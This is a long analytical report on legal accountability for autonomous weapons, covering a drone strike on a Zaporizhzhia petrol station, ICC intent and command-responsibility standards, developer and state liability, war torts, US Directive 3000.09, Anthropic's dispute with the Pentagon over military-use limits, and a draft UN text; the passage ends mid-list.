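Ukrainian courts and the International Criminal Court could both try the people who planned and launched the attack. Ukrainian prosecutors regularly open war-crimes cases after drone strikes under Article 438 of the criminal code. *Hostile attacks in the regions of Ukraine*, published by the Prosecutor General's Office of Ukraine, shows this for attacks in 2025. No charges over the petrol station attack are publicly known. The International Criminal Court can try Russians for war crimes committed in Ukraine, although Russia is not a member. In 2024 it issued arrest warrants for four senior Russian military figures, including the former defence minister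 Sergei Shoigu, over strikes on Ukraine's power grid.

At the ICC, the prosecution would have to prove intent and knowledge. Unless another provision sets a different standard, Article 30 of the Rome Statute defines what this means for each part of a crime:

- Conduct: the accused must have meant to do the act, such as launching the drone.
- Consequence: the accused must have meant to cause the result, or have been aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events".
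- Circumstance: the accused must have been aware of the relevant fact, for example that the station served civilians.

The word "will" makes this a strict test. In 2009, ICC judges decided that the accused must have regarded the result as virtually certain, so it is not enough to foresee that people may die and accept the risk. Someone who launched a drone thinking "there may be customers, but I'll take the chance" would not have intended the customers' deaths in this sense.

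The person who launched the drone could still be liable, because the most promising charge does not depend on the deaths. Intentionally directing an attack against a civilian object is a war crime even if the weapon misses and nobody is hurt, so it does not matter that a wall stopped the drone. The prosecution would have to prove that the petrol station was civilian, that the accused knew the facts that made it so, and that the accused aimed at it anyway.

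The defence would probably reply that the station was a military objective. In a city near the front, army vehicles may well fill up at ordinary petrol stations, and destroying fuel an army depends on can bring a military advantage. Neither Meduza nor The Insider mentions any military use of this station. Additional Protocol I, which binds both Russia and Ukraine, requires attackers to treat an object that normally serves civilians as civilian if its military use is in doubt. If the station was a lawful target, the prosecution could still charge whoever launched the drone with a disproportionate attack, but would have to show that this person knew the expected civilian harm would be clearly excessive.

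Other courts have accepted less than virtual certainty. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia tried Stanislav Galić, who commanded the Bosnian Serb forces around Sarajevo before Dragomir Milošević. Its judges held in 2003 that recklessness was enough, though negligence was not. The prosecution had to show that a reasonable person in the attacker's position could not have believed the victim was a combatant. The appeals judges raised Galić's sentence to life imprisonment.

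Ukraine's criminal code also treats an act as intentional if the person foresaw its harmful consequences and did not want them but consciously let them happen. Ukrainian courts can try defendants in their absence, so a person who launched the drone and stays in Russia is more likely to be convicted in Zaporizhzhia than in The Hague.

The results would probably look like this:

| What the launcher knew | At the ICC | In a court that accepts recklessness |
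|---|---|---|
| The station served only civilians | Guilty of attacking a civilian object | Guilty |
| It might serve only civilians, but the launcher did not check | Probably not guilty | Probably guilty |
| The army fuelled there, and some customers might die | Guilty only if the launcher knew the civilian harm would be clearly excessive | Much the same, since Protocol I also requires knowledge here |
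| There was good reason to think it was a closed military depot | Not guilty | Not guilty |

A planner may have known more than the launcher because a planner sees more launches. Suppose each drone has a one-in-ten chance of killing a civilian. The chance that *n* drones kill at least one is 1 − 0.9ⁿ, which is 47 per cent for six drones, 88 per cent for twenty and 99.5 per cent for fifty. An officer who orders fifty launches can therefore be virtually certain that at least one civilian will die, while a soldier who launches one of those drones takes a one-in-ten risk. The prosecution could use this against the planner only if the judges agreed to treat the series as a single attack. No international court has yet tried anyone over an autonomous weapon, so nobody knows whether they would.

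### Whether choosing a category removes guilt

Castellanos-Jankiewicz asks who intended the deaths in Zaporizhzhia when the operators "selected a target category, not a victim". He argues that the software is trained to recognize a type of target, not the specific object it will hit. Without a communications link to the drone, only what people entered before launch can count against them. He thinks a commander whose weapon kills unforeseeably, with no one watching, is unlikely to be prosecuted because international criminal law requires intent tied to a specific attack.

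However, a person can commit murder without choosing a victim, as when someone leaves a bomb on a train and it kills a passenger. The description also fits this strike badly, because by most accounts people chose a particular petrol station and left only the last few metres to the drone. It is a much better fit for the test near Chasiv Yar, where people chose only an area.

Choosing a target category can also be a crime in itself. An officer who chooses "enemy air-defence radar" has a good defence if the weapon hits something else, because nearly everything that matches that category is a lawful target. But most of what matches "propane tank at a petrol station" is civilian property, so whoever knowingly chose that category has already made the decision the law forbids, even without picking out an individual tank.

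The lawyer Michael Schmitt gave the standard answer to arguments of this kind in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law: A Reply to the Critics* (2013). He argued that a person decides how to program the weapon and whether to launch it, and is responsible for those decisions even if nobody controls the individual attack. By this reasoning, whoever launched the drone in the Zaporizhzhia case is responsible for the harm they could foresee. It was obvious that people would be at or near a petrol station in a large city. The risk that a drone would hit a building on the way was also obvious, at least to anyone who had seen the results of the tests since May. In the four days before the strike, according to РБК-Україна, Russian attacks on the city had killed a worker at a parcel office and damaged a block of flats.

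The malfunction is also a weak defence for the person who launched the drone. If the drone had worked as intended, it would have blown up propane tanks at a petrol station with people around, which could easily have killed more than three. It is easier to argue that deaths were unforeseeable when the planned attack was safe for bystanders and an unusual fault caused the deaths.

Castellanos-Jankiewicz is still right that being able to foresee a death is less than knowing it will happen, and the ICC requires knowledge. By Himmelreich's moral test, anyone who chose to take the risk has to answer for it, but an ICC judge could agree and still have to acquit the person who launched the drone of killing. This gap between moral responsibility and criminal liability is widest when the target category is lawful. If a drone sent to attack military trucks kills a family in a similar truck, and its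 users had thought this possible but unlikely, the ICC probably could not convict any of them.

### The commander

A commander who ordered the attack is liable in the same way as the launcher. Otherwise the prosecution could turn to command responsibility, for which Article 28 of the Rome Statute sets four conditions:

1. Forces under the commander's effective control committed a crime that the court can try.
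2. The commander knew, or in the circumstances should have known, that they were committing it or about to.
3. The commander failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or repress it, or to refer it to the competent authorities.
4. The crime resulted from the commander's failure to exercise proper control.

"Should have known" is a much lower standard than Article 30's virtual certainty. It covers an officer who was merely careless about what the troops were doing.

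The idea goes back mainly to the case of the Japanese general Tomoyuki Yamashita, whose troops massacred civilians in the Philippines in 1944 and 1945. A US military commission convicted him of failing to control them, and he was hanged in 1946 after the Supreme Court refused to intervene. Yamashita said he had known nothing of the massacres because American attacks had cut his communications. Justice Frank Murphy dissented, objecting that the Americans were blaming Yamashita for a loss of control they had done their best to cause.

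A Russian commander might make a similar argument about Ukrainian jamming. But Yamashita lost contact with soldiers he had already deployed, whereas a commander who sends a drone without an antenna knows before launch that it cannot be called back. The commander should therefore take measures before launch, when he or she can still choose another weapon or forbid flights over the city.

In its leading case, the ICC looked more carefully at what a commander could have done. Jean-Pierre Bemba, a Congolese politician, sent his militia into the Central African Republic in 2002, where its members murdered, raped and pillaged. The court convicted him in 2016 and sentenced him to 18 years, but the appeals judges acquitted him two years later by three votes to two. The majority held that the trial judges had paid too little attention to the difficulty of investigating crimes from a distance in a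 foreign country, and that a commander need not take every measure that looks possible in hindsight. Distance is a weaker excuse for a commander of autonomous drones, because the most useful precautions are taken at home.

The commander cannot be responsible for a crime by the drone, because only a person can commit a crime. Human Rights Watch argued in *Mind the Gap* (2015) that command responsibility therefore does not cover what a fully autonomous weapon does on its own. A commander's duty to punish subordinates also makes no sense when the subordinate is a machine.

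Article 28 applies only if a human subordinate committed a crime. If the person who launched the drone knowingly attacked a civilian petrol station, a commander who should have known about it can be guilty too. But if the launcher honestly believed the station was a military depot, the launcher committed no crime and Article 28 doesn't apply, even if the commander was careless in providing the information. A commander who knew the station was civilian and used the launcher's ignorance to attack it could still be guilty of committing the crime through the launcher.

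Later events could count against the commanders. УНН's *Армия рф атаковала АЗС в Запорожье* ("The Russian army attacked a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia") reports that a drone hit a petrol station in the city on 9 July, killing one person and wounding three. Радіо Свобода's *Російський дрон атакував АЗС у Запоріжжі, є поранені* ("A Russian drone attacked a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, there are wounded") describes another strike that injured women nearby. Neither outlet calls the drones autonomous. But if the same commander was in charge each time, that commander could hardly claim after 6 July not to have known what such attacks do. An unbroken series of attacks also suggests that nobody tried to stop them, though it would be stronger evidence of a policy, and therefore of orders from above.

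### The developers

Someone trained the drone's software to recognise propane tanks. Under Article 25 of the Rome Statute, people who help with a crime, including by providing the means, are guilty if they do so "for the purpose of facilitating" it. A developer who wanted to win the war or to be paid could argue that their purpose was not to help attack civilians. The same article has a less demanding rule for people who intentionally contribute to a crime by a group with a common purpose. They need only know that the group intends to commit the crime.

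Other courts have generally required only that the helper knew the assistance would contribute to a crime and that it had a substantial effect on the crime. After the Second World War, a British military court tried three members of a Hamburg firm that had supplied the SS with Zyklon B, the poison gas used at Auschwitz. The owner, Bruno Tesch, and his deputy, Karl Weinbacher, had both known what the gas was for, and the court convicted them and sentenced them to death. It acquitted the firm's technician, Joachim Drosihn, after the judge advocate questioned whether a man in his position could have influenced the supply.

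The case suggests how a court might divide responsibility in a drone company. A manager who accepted an order for software that finds civilian fuel tanks, knowing that the army would use it on petrol stations, is in a position like Tesch's. An engineer who wrote the code that keeps the drone level is closer to Drosihn. The person who labelled the training images is harder to compare with either man. Someone who labels thousands of propane tanks has a fairly good idea of what the weapon will attack, but army camps also have propane tanks, and the labeller may have had no say in the project.

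The freelancers in Anthropic's report were developing software that could select targets, including a category called "person", and order a detonation without human involvement. They trained it on footage of combat in Ukraine to tell "enemy" from "friendly", and planned missions around front-line cities. They claimed to have funding from the Russian defence ministry, which Anthropic could not verify. If an army used this software to kill civilians, those details would help show what the freelancers knew. But they could be liable for aiding a crime only if someone committed or attempted it, and Anthropic found no sign that the system had been used in combat. Including "person" as a target category is also not a crime in itself, because the category covers soldiers, who can be lawful targets.

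Nvidia, which made the computer, has a much weaker link to any crime. The company told The New York Times that it does not sell these computers in Russia and cannot trace each one after resale, according to The Insider. They are ordinary robot components, and making one no more aids a war crime than making a truck engine does. A reseller who knowingly supplied a Russian drone factory would be in a worse position, but would probably first face charges for breaking export controls, which are easier to prove because they require no link to a particular attack. The Insider reports that Ukrainian intelligence found the same type of computer in a new Russian cruise missile, made in March 2025, long after the West had restricted such exports.

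### The state

Russia can be responsible for the attack even if no individual is guilty. Article 91 of Additional Protocol I makes a party to a war responsible for everything its armed forces do, and requires it to pay compensation for violations if the case demands it. The victims' families would have to show that the drone came from the Russian armed forces and that the attack broke the law, either because the station was civilian or because the planners neglected feasible precautions, such as verifying the target. They would not have to show who launched the drone or what that person was thinking.

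This makes the case against Russia much easier to prove than a case against any soldier, but few courts could hear it. The European Court of Human Rights has no jurisdiction over what Russia has done since September 2022, because the Council of Europe expelled Russia. The International Court of Justice can hear only disputes that both states have agreed to submit, and Russia has not agreed to a general case about how it conducts the war.

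Compensation is still possible without trials of individuals. After Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, the UN set up a commission that awarded $52.4 billion to about 1.5 million claimants and paid them out of Iraq's oil revenue over three decades. For Ukraine, the Council of Europe has set up a register in The Hague where people can file claims for losses including the death of a close relative. In December 2025, more than thirty states signed a convention to create a commission that would decide these claims. Russia is not taking part, so the families may be awarded compensation long before there is money to pay it.

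A state generally owes compensation only if it has broken a rule, so some accidents with autonomous weapons may go uncompensated. Russia might have broken no rule if the petrol station had been a military fuel depot, the planners had had good reason to expect no civilians nearby, and the drone had passed proper tests before it hit a wall and killed three passers-by. Russia would then owe the victims' families nothing.

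### Rebecca Crootof's war torts

The American law professor Rebecca Crootof has proposed two versions of a remedy. In *War Torts: Accountability for Autonomous Weapons* (2016), she points out that an autonomous weapon might sink a cruise ship or destroy a village without anyone having acted intentionally or recklessly. Criminal law doesn't suit such cases, because it exists to punish moral wrongdoing. She compares them to the accidents of the Industrial Revolution, when factories and railways unintentionally injured many people. Courts responded by developing tort law, under which those who cause harm pay for it whether or not they committed a crime. She proposes that states likewise pay for serious violations of the law of war by their autonomous weapons, even if no one is proved to be at fault.

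Her later article, *War Torts* (2022), would require states to pay for civilian harm in war whether or not the attack was lawful, and whatever weapon they used. The families of the passers-by at the imaginary fuel depot would be compensated under this proposal, but they might get nothing under her earlier one, since it is unclear whether the accident was a violation.

One argument for such a rule is that it gives armies a reason to be careful before launch. The expected cost of a launch is

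chance of killing civilians × average number killed × payment per death

With invented figures of a 2 per cent risk per launch, three deaths and $100,000 per death, this adds $6,000 to the cost of each launch, many times the price of the drone's computer. Better obstacle avoidance that halved the risk would save $3,000 per launch and would probably pay for itself. To respond to this incentive, an army would only need to count the deaths, not understand or explain every decision the software makes. The Israeli military's reported failure to check who had died in strikes on junior militants would then be a financial problem as well as a moral one.

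Critics can object that rich states would come to accept civilian deaths because they could afford the compensation. Crootof answers that war torts would supplement criminal law, so a person who deliberately attacks civilians would still face prosecution, just as a murderer can face both a criminal trial and a civil suit. This answer is fair as long as prosecutions remain possible. If governments began to offer money instead of investigations, families would be compensated without learning who had chosen the target.

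Getting states to agree would be harder. Those most likely to use autonomous weapons would have to pay for accidents that currently cost them nothing, and an international body would need access to battlefields to establish whose drone killed whom. In Zaporizhzhia, the wreckage and the unencrypted computers made this comparatively easy to establish.

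## US Directive 3000.09 and Anthropic's limits on military use

Any court that heard a case about the Zaporizhzhia strike would do so only after people had died. The US military's Directive 3000.09 applies beforehand. Since 2012, it has set release conditions for autonomous weapons as a class, much as a commander sets them for a single mission. In 2026 the company Anthropic insisted on a stricter condition, that the Pentagon not use Anthropic's models for fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon excluded the company from its supply chain.

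### What the directive requires

The directive does not ban autonomous weapons, but three senior officials must approve one before formal development begins: the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Before troops receive the weapon, it needs a second approval, with the under secretary for acquisition replacing the one for research and engineering. Lawyers review the weapon at both stages. If the military need is urgent, the deputy secretary can waive the senior officials' review.

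The directive requires tests to show that the weapon works in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts to it, and that it completes its attacks within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't stay within those limits, it must break off the attack or get further input from an operator. The Ukrainian drones of 2024 had no link to an operator, so under this rule they would have needed a reliable way to break off. If machine learning changes how a weapon operates, the military must test it again.

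A drone that hunts for a single radar needs the approval of senior officials twice, but the exemptions are wide. Semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets an operator has selected, do not need this approval, nor do supervised weapons that defend a crewed ship or a base against incoming missiles. The directive does not cover mines, unarmed vehicles, cyber capabilities or any software that is not part of a weapon. Software that proposes a thousand targets a day therefore needs no senior approval, and the hacking agents that the US Army plans would also fall outside the directive, as would Agent Network.

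The directive's central standard is that weapons must let people "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". In 2018 the US government called "appropriate" a flexible term because the right level varies with the weapon and the situation. The phrase also does not require manual control, since people can exercise their judgment when they decide how, when, where and why to use the weapon.

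That reading makes sense for missile defence, where nobody could approve each shot, but a standard this flexible is hard to breach. If a commander sent drones over a city after looking at a map for five minutes, an inquiry would have to decide how much judgment was appropriate without guidance from the directive.

The current version of Directive 3000.09 dates from January 2023 and was still in force in spring 2026. Pete Hegseth's AI strategy of January 2026 could weaken it without amending it, because the strategy's Barrier Removal Board can waive requirements not set by statute, and the directive is only departmental policy. Federal laws require the Pentagon to report changes to the directive to Congress within 30 days, notify Congress of waivers issued under it and, until the end of 2029, report every year on the autonomous weapons it has approved and deployed. These laws help Congress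 notice a lapse but don't give it a vote on any particular weapon.

### Reviewing a weapon that changes

The legal reviews correspond to Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, which requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The United States has not joined the Protocol but has reviewed its weapons under its own policy since the 1970s.

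Reviewers of a rifle or a bomb can examine its effects on people and its accuracy, and leave it to the attacker to tell soldiers from civilians. An autonomous weapon does part of the job of telling them apart, so reviewers must also judge how well its software recognises targets in different surroundings. A radar-hunting drone that is lawful over the open sea may not be lawful over a port full of civilian radars.

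Machine learning makes this harder because reviewers can't read the weapon's behaviour from its code and have to infer it from tests. If a weapon attacks the wrong target with probability *p*, the chance that it passes *n* independent trials without an error is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To be 95 per cent confident that the error rate is below one in a hundred, testers need 299 trials without an error. For one in a thousand, they need 2,995. If an update changes the software enough, they have to start again. Hegseth wants new models in use within 30 days of their release, so testers would have to run about 100 trials a day to meet the stricter level. Even then, the result would hold only for conditions like those in the tests.

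Reviewers can avoid part of the problem by approving one fixed version. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the ruling in one of Anthropic's lawsuits, Claude models do not change once the Pentagon has installed them. Anthropic can only replace a model with a new one, and the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each model before approving it. This makes a review possible if people take the time to do it.

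Outsiders can rarely check whether they did, because Article 36 does not oblige states to publish their reviews. Lawyers also dispute whether the article covers software that only proposes targets. Publishing a review, or at least giving it to the commander, would help divide responsibility. A reviewer who approved a weapon only for use in empty desert is not to blame if an officer uses it in a town, as long as the officer knew about the limit.

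### Deveraux's four principles

Deveraux (2026), in *A Human-Centric Framework*, a monograph from the US Army War College, counts nearly two dozen uses of "appropriate" in the short directive. Brennan Deveraux complains that it explains how to get a weapon approved but barely explains how to use one. He thinks the debate about the loop has fixed attention on the last moments of a strike. In his view a person is always in the loop, because people design the weapon, give it a mission and choose when and where to launch it. He proposes four principles:

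- Certification: the people who plan for and operate autonomous weapons need special training. One organisation, such as the Army's Fires Center of Excellence, would be in charge of it, and operators would earn a formal qualification through coursework and simulated missions.
- Authority: policy should state which commanders may release which weapons. A division might control those that hunt deep in enemy territory, and a brigade or battalion the less controversial ones. If a certified staff has planned a lawful attack, that counts as appropriate human judgment.
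- Restrictions: the Pentagon could forbid attacks on people, or on wheeled vehicles that resemble civilian ones. Deveraux mostly prefers limits that suit the mission. Staff would work through a checklist that covers flight paths, areas, permitted targets, the time a weapon may operate without human contact, and the reason for using an autonomous weapon at all.
- Accountability: after an unintended attack, people with technical expertise would investigate. A database of mishaps, like the one for aviation safety, would pass on what they learned.

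The checklist is the most useful part because it turns a vague standard into questions an investigator can ask. If the planners of the Ukrainian test had filled one in, they would have written "everything in the area" under permitted targets, and a superior could have rejected that entry.

The principle of authority is weaker. If planning by a certified staff always counts as enough judgment, a commander can meet the standard with a plan nobody thought hard about. The claim that people are always in the loop has the same drawback, since it is true even of a reckless launch.

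Deveraux suggests that autonomous weapons could find enemy command posts by searching for tents with heavy electromagnetic emissions, but a field hospital or an aid agency's camp might also fit that target profile. He also recalls the Low Cost Autonomous Attack Submunition, a small munition that searched for ground targets by itself and did well in tests. Former deputy defence secretary Robert Work says the Pentagon never fielded it because leaders feared it would hit the wrong things, especially as the search area grew or the mission lasted longer.

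Deveraux's approach to accountability stresses learning over punishment. He says that a mishap does not necessarily mean the Army must fire anyone. He also says that troops about to be overrun need less certainty about a target than people planning an attack near civilians. Both points are reasonable, but the lessons would go to the people who develop, train with and use the weapons, so the victims' families might never see the findings.

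### What Anthropic refused to allow

US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for Pentagon work allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but always barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These restrictions existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude and had no technical means to enforce the limits.

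In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses" instead, and Hegseth's January strategy required such a clause in the department's AI contracts. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two. On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to agree. If he refused, Hegseth would declare Anthropic a supply chain risk, or possibly use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the limits. Judge Rita Lin, who wrote the district court's order, later pointed out that the first threat implied the company was a danger to national security and the second implied it was essential to it.

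Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. In early March the Pentagon formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk and ordered staff to remove its products within 180 days.

### Who should decide

The government held that military decisions belong to the president and the people he appoints. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to seize "veto power" over operations. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with the company, said its leaders had told him in December that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the limits.

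Michael was also alarmed that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a secret operation. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) notes that media reports linked the episode to the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January. Michael wrote that it raised doubts about whether Anthropic might make its software stop working. Lin found no evidence that the company had sought any role in operations beyond its two limits or tried to stop this use of Claude. Amodei had told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to it.

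The concern about dependence has support beyond that incident. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a vendor creates operational uncertainty if it reserves control over lawful uses of AI that the military relies on. On this view, an officer in battle should not have to wonder whether a plan breaches a supplier's terms.

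Anthropic said it was not second-guessing the military. It argued that it knew its models' weaknesses, that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier.

The wording of the contract mattered because Directive 3000.09 lets senior officials approve fully autonomous weapons, so a contract allowing "all lawful uses" would include them. The Pentagon can also rewrite the directive on its own, but it needs the other side's consent to change a contract.

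Anthropic's argument is stronger for weapons than for surveillance. A model's maker is well placed to answer technical questions, such as how often the model mistakes a bus for a tank. But a government that voters can remove should decide whether the risk is worth taking and how closely the state may watch its citizens. A company can still decline to sell for a use it considers dangerous, and the government can then buy from someone else. Neither side disputed that the Pentagon was free to do this, and their court case was about the additional penalties.

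### Two courts, two rulings

The Pentagon had invoked two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge each in a different court, as the law firm Jones Walker explains. Anthropic won a preliminary ruling in California on 26 March, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon's 'supply chain risk' designation* (2026). On 8 April the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, refused to suspend the other designation. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that its judges were reluctant to manage how the Pentagon obtains vital AI "during an active military conflict". The final rulings also went in opposite directions:

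| | District court in California, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252, a narrower law on military procurement | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Source of the risk | An "adversary" who may sabotage a system | "Any person" who may manipulate a product to deny its function |
| Why the government acted | To punish the company for its criticism | Because the company refused an essential contract term |
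| Result | Designation set aside | Exclusion upheld by two votes to one |

Lin called the government's evidence slim. The government had withdrawn its claim that Anthropic could access installed models, and the day after the formal designation, Michael had emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. Lin held that the government had violated Anthropic's rights to free speech and due process, and that Hegseth had no authority to bar military contractors from all dealings with Anthropic.

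The majority in Washington did not need to find any hostility, because it held that the law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". It also held that Anthropic shapes what Claude will and won't do each time it trains a new version. Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read the law as aimed at subversive and deceptive acts, and thought it did not cover a contractor that openly enforces restrictions the government dislikes.

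CCIA, an association of technology companies, finds the ruling troubling in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) because it leaves contractors unsure what else might make them a risk. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports that Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that it would probably agree to a rehearing. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal against Lin's ruling.

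Neither court decided whether Claude is fit for use in autonomous weapons, but both sides made arguments that could matter in a later case about civilian deaths. Anthropic emphasised how little control it has over a model after delivery, which would make its contractual limits look like a weak safeguard. The government emphasised how much a developer's training decisions shape a model's behaviour in military use, and a victim's lawyer could quote that in a suit against the developer.

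### Whether a supplier's conditions make it responsible

A condition in a contract works like the weight limit on Simpson and Müller's bridge, where the blame falls on the driver who ignores the limit. If a supplier says its model is not reliable enough to choose human targets and an army uses it for that anyway, most of the blame shifts to the army, which can no longer say it did not know the model was unreliable.

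If Anthropic really had required a phone call for each exception, the employee who answered would have decided whether an attack could go ahead, perhaps with less information than the officer calling. That employee would also have shared responsibility for the result. This is a good reason for suppliers to set general limits in advance and stay out of operations.

A supplier that sets a limit also takes on obligations if it learns of a breach. If a company discovers its model in a weapon it has called unsafe and keeps supplying updates, it can hardly rely on its terms of use to avoid responsibility. Anthropic cannot see what the Pentagon does with Claude, so it is less likely to learn of a breach, and the limit protects people only if the Pentagon respects it.

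A supplier that sets no conditions is still responsible for how it trained and tested its model and what it told the buyer. Hegseth told Anthropic that other vendors had never raised the same concerns. If their models have similar weaknesses, those vendors are in a worse position than a company that warned the buyer, because the buyer had less chance to avoid any resulting harm. Developers' criminal liability also depends on what people knew and did, whatever the contract permits.

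A supplier could accept "all lawful uses" of its model and still warn the Pentagon about the model's limits by disclosing its error rates and a list of tasks at which it fails. The government would still decide how to use the model, and there would be a record of what it knew. The ruling in Washington makes this approach more attractive, since Henderson warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same designation. But a company afraid of losing its contracts might also soften its warnings.

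### Lawsuits against developers and contractors

Outside the military, victims of an AI agent can try to sue its developer. US law generally makes employers pay for harm that employees cause in the course of their work, even if the employer was careful. No settled rule of this kind covers AI agents, so a victim usually has to prove that people at the company were negligent or that the product was defective. Weil (2026), in *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*, wants to change the law so that AI companies are liable for their systems' conduct. Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, finds that the gaps are most serious for the developers of the underlying models.

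Schneier (2026) reports in *AI and Liability* that a German court held Google liable in June 2026 for AI summaries in its search results, rejecting the defence that users can check the answers themselves. Military suppliers could similarly argue that a commander makes the final decision. The German ruling binds only the parties to that dispute, but its reasoning would apply more strongly to an officer who has seconds to review a target than to someone reading a web page at leisure.

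Military contractors have additional protection in American courts. The leading case began when a Marine helicopter crashed into the sea off Virginia and its co-pilot, David Boyle, drowned because he could not open the escape hatch. His father sued the manufacturer. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988) the Supreme Court ruled that a supplier is not liable for a design defect in military equipment if three conditions hold:

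1. The government approved reasonably precise specifications.
2. The equipment conformed to them.
3. The supplier warned the government of dangers that it knew about and the government did not.

The third condition gives suppliers a reason to disclose their products' faults. The first is much easier to apply to a helicopter hatch than to a language model. An engineer can draw a hatch and an official can approve the drawing, but nobody writes a specification for how a commercial model will describe a school beside a naval base. A developer whose model the Pentagon adopted within a month of its public release might struggle to show that the government had approved the relevant part of the design.

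The developer would probably not need that defence for deaths in combat. The law that allows people to sue the US government for negligence excludes claims arising from combatant activities in wartime, and some courts have extended the exclusion to contractors. In 1988 the crew of the cruiser USS Vincennes mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people on board. Relatives sued the United States and companies that had helped build the Aegis air-defence system the crew had relied on. A federal appeals court dismissed the claims against both in *Koohi v. United States* (1992). The US government later agreed to pay the families $61.8 million without accepting legal liability.

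The parents of the children killed in Minab would face the same obstacle if they sued a software company, even if they could prove that its product contributed to the strike. Contractors are more exposed to liability when they do something the government neither ordered nor approved, such as hiding test results.

This matters more because of the Trump administration's approach to AI safety. *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the White House wants to rely on lawsuits instead of new rules, that experts doubt existing law covers agents that act against their users' wishes, and that Congress is drafting bills. Any pressure lawsuits put on developers to be careful will be weakest in war, where the people an agent harms are least likely to be heard in an American court.

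## The UN text on human responsibility for autonomous weapons

The Pentagon can rewrite Directive 3000.09 on its own, and a supplier's contract binds only those who sign it. For more than a decade, governments have sought rules that would apply to every army. They meet in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with 128 member states and protocols that restrict weapons such as mines and incendiary bombs. In September 2026, after three years of drafting, their expert group adopted a text on lethal autonomous weapons. The text is not a treaty and binds nobody. Governments called it a set of "elements of an instrument", which left open whether the instrument would ever be law. The group works by consensus, so the text is roughly the minimum that the United States, Russia, China and Ukraine could all accept.

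### Which weapons the text covers

The *Rolling text*, a draft dated 18 December 2025 from the Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (GGE on LAWS), covers weapons that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening in those tasks. A weapon is still covered if a person set the parameters of its targets beforehand. Lavender, Maven and Agent Network fall outside the text because people approve their recommendations.

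On the last day of the September session, the chair, Robert in den Bosch, recorded how the group understood the final definition. According to the United Nations transcript, the definition depends on what a weapon can do, regardless of what its makers designed it for. It includes weapons that are given only a category of target and select the individual objects themselves. A weapon sent against a "specific group of targets" that planners have identified, such as a particular enemy formation, seems to fall outside it. The Harpy and the drones of the 2024 Ukrainian test clearly fit the definition. The Zaporizhzhia drone is harder to classify because, by most accounts, people chose the petrol station and left only the choice of tank to the drone.

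### What it requires on responsibility

The December draft starts from the principle that states, parties to a conflict and individuals remain responsible and accountable for their decisions about these weapons, because neither can be transferred to a machine. Sparrow and his critics would all accept this principle, which rules out the excuse that the machine decided but does not settle which of the people involved should be held accountable.

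The draft then requires states to ensure that individuals are accountable, including by operating the weapons within "a responsible chain of human command and control". In such a chain, an officer orders each launch and a superior supervises that officer. The engineers who trained the software usually work outside it. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots welcomed these paragraphs in its *Statement on Box V* (2026) but argued that people can be meaningfully responsible only if they have meaningful control over the weapon.

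To promote responsibility and reduce the risk of unintended attacks, states should also provide:

- interfaces that the people using the weapon can understand
- guidance and instructions, such as policies, doctrine and procedures
- training in those instructions and in what the weapon's autonomous functions can and cannot do in the expected circumstances

These measures affect who is to blame after a wrongful attack. An officer whose training covered the weapon's tendency to mistake weather radars for military ones can't plead ignorance. If the army never provided that training, much of the blame moves up to those who fielded the weapon.

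States must also take steps to prevent and suppress violations by people or on territory under their jurisdiction, and must have effective internal mechanisms to investigate, report and act on incidents. Requiring only internal mechanisms is a large concession. The Pentagon's unpublished inquiry into the Minab strike would meet this requirement if the strike had involved an autonomous weapon.

### Judgement and control, mostly before launch

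The December draft's central phrase is "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Judgement here means that a person assesses whether the use of the weapon is lawful. Control means that people can limit the weapon's effects. "Context-appropriate" means that there is no fixed amount of either, so a gun that defends a ship against missiles may need less supervision than a drone near a town. The US directive's "appropriate levels" of judgment are just as flexible, but the draft adds five measures by which states should achieve them:

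- A responsible chain of command operates the weapon, and a person assesses the legal obligations, with due regard for ethical considerations.
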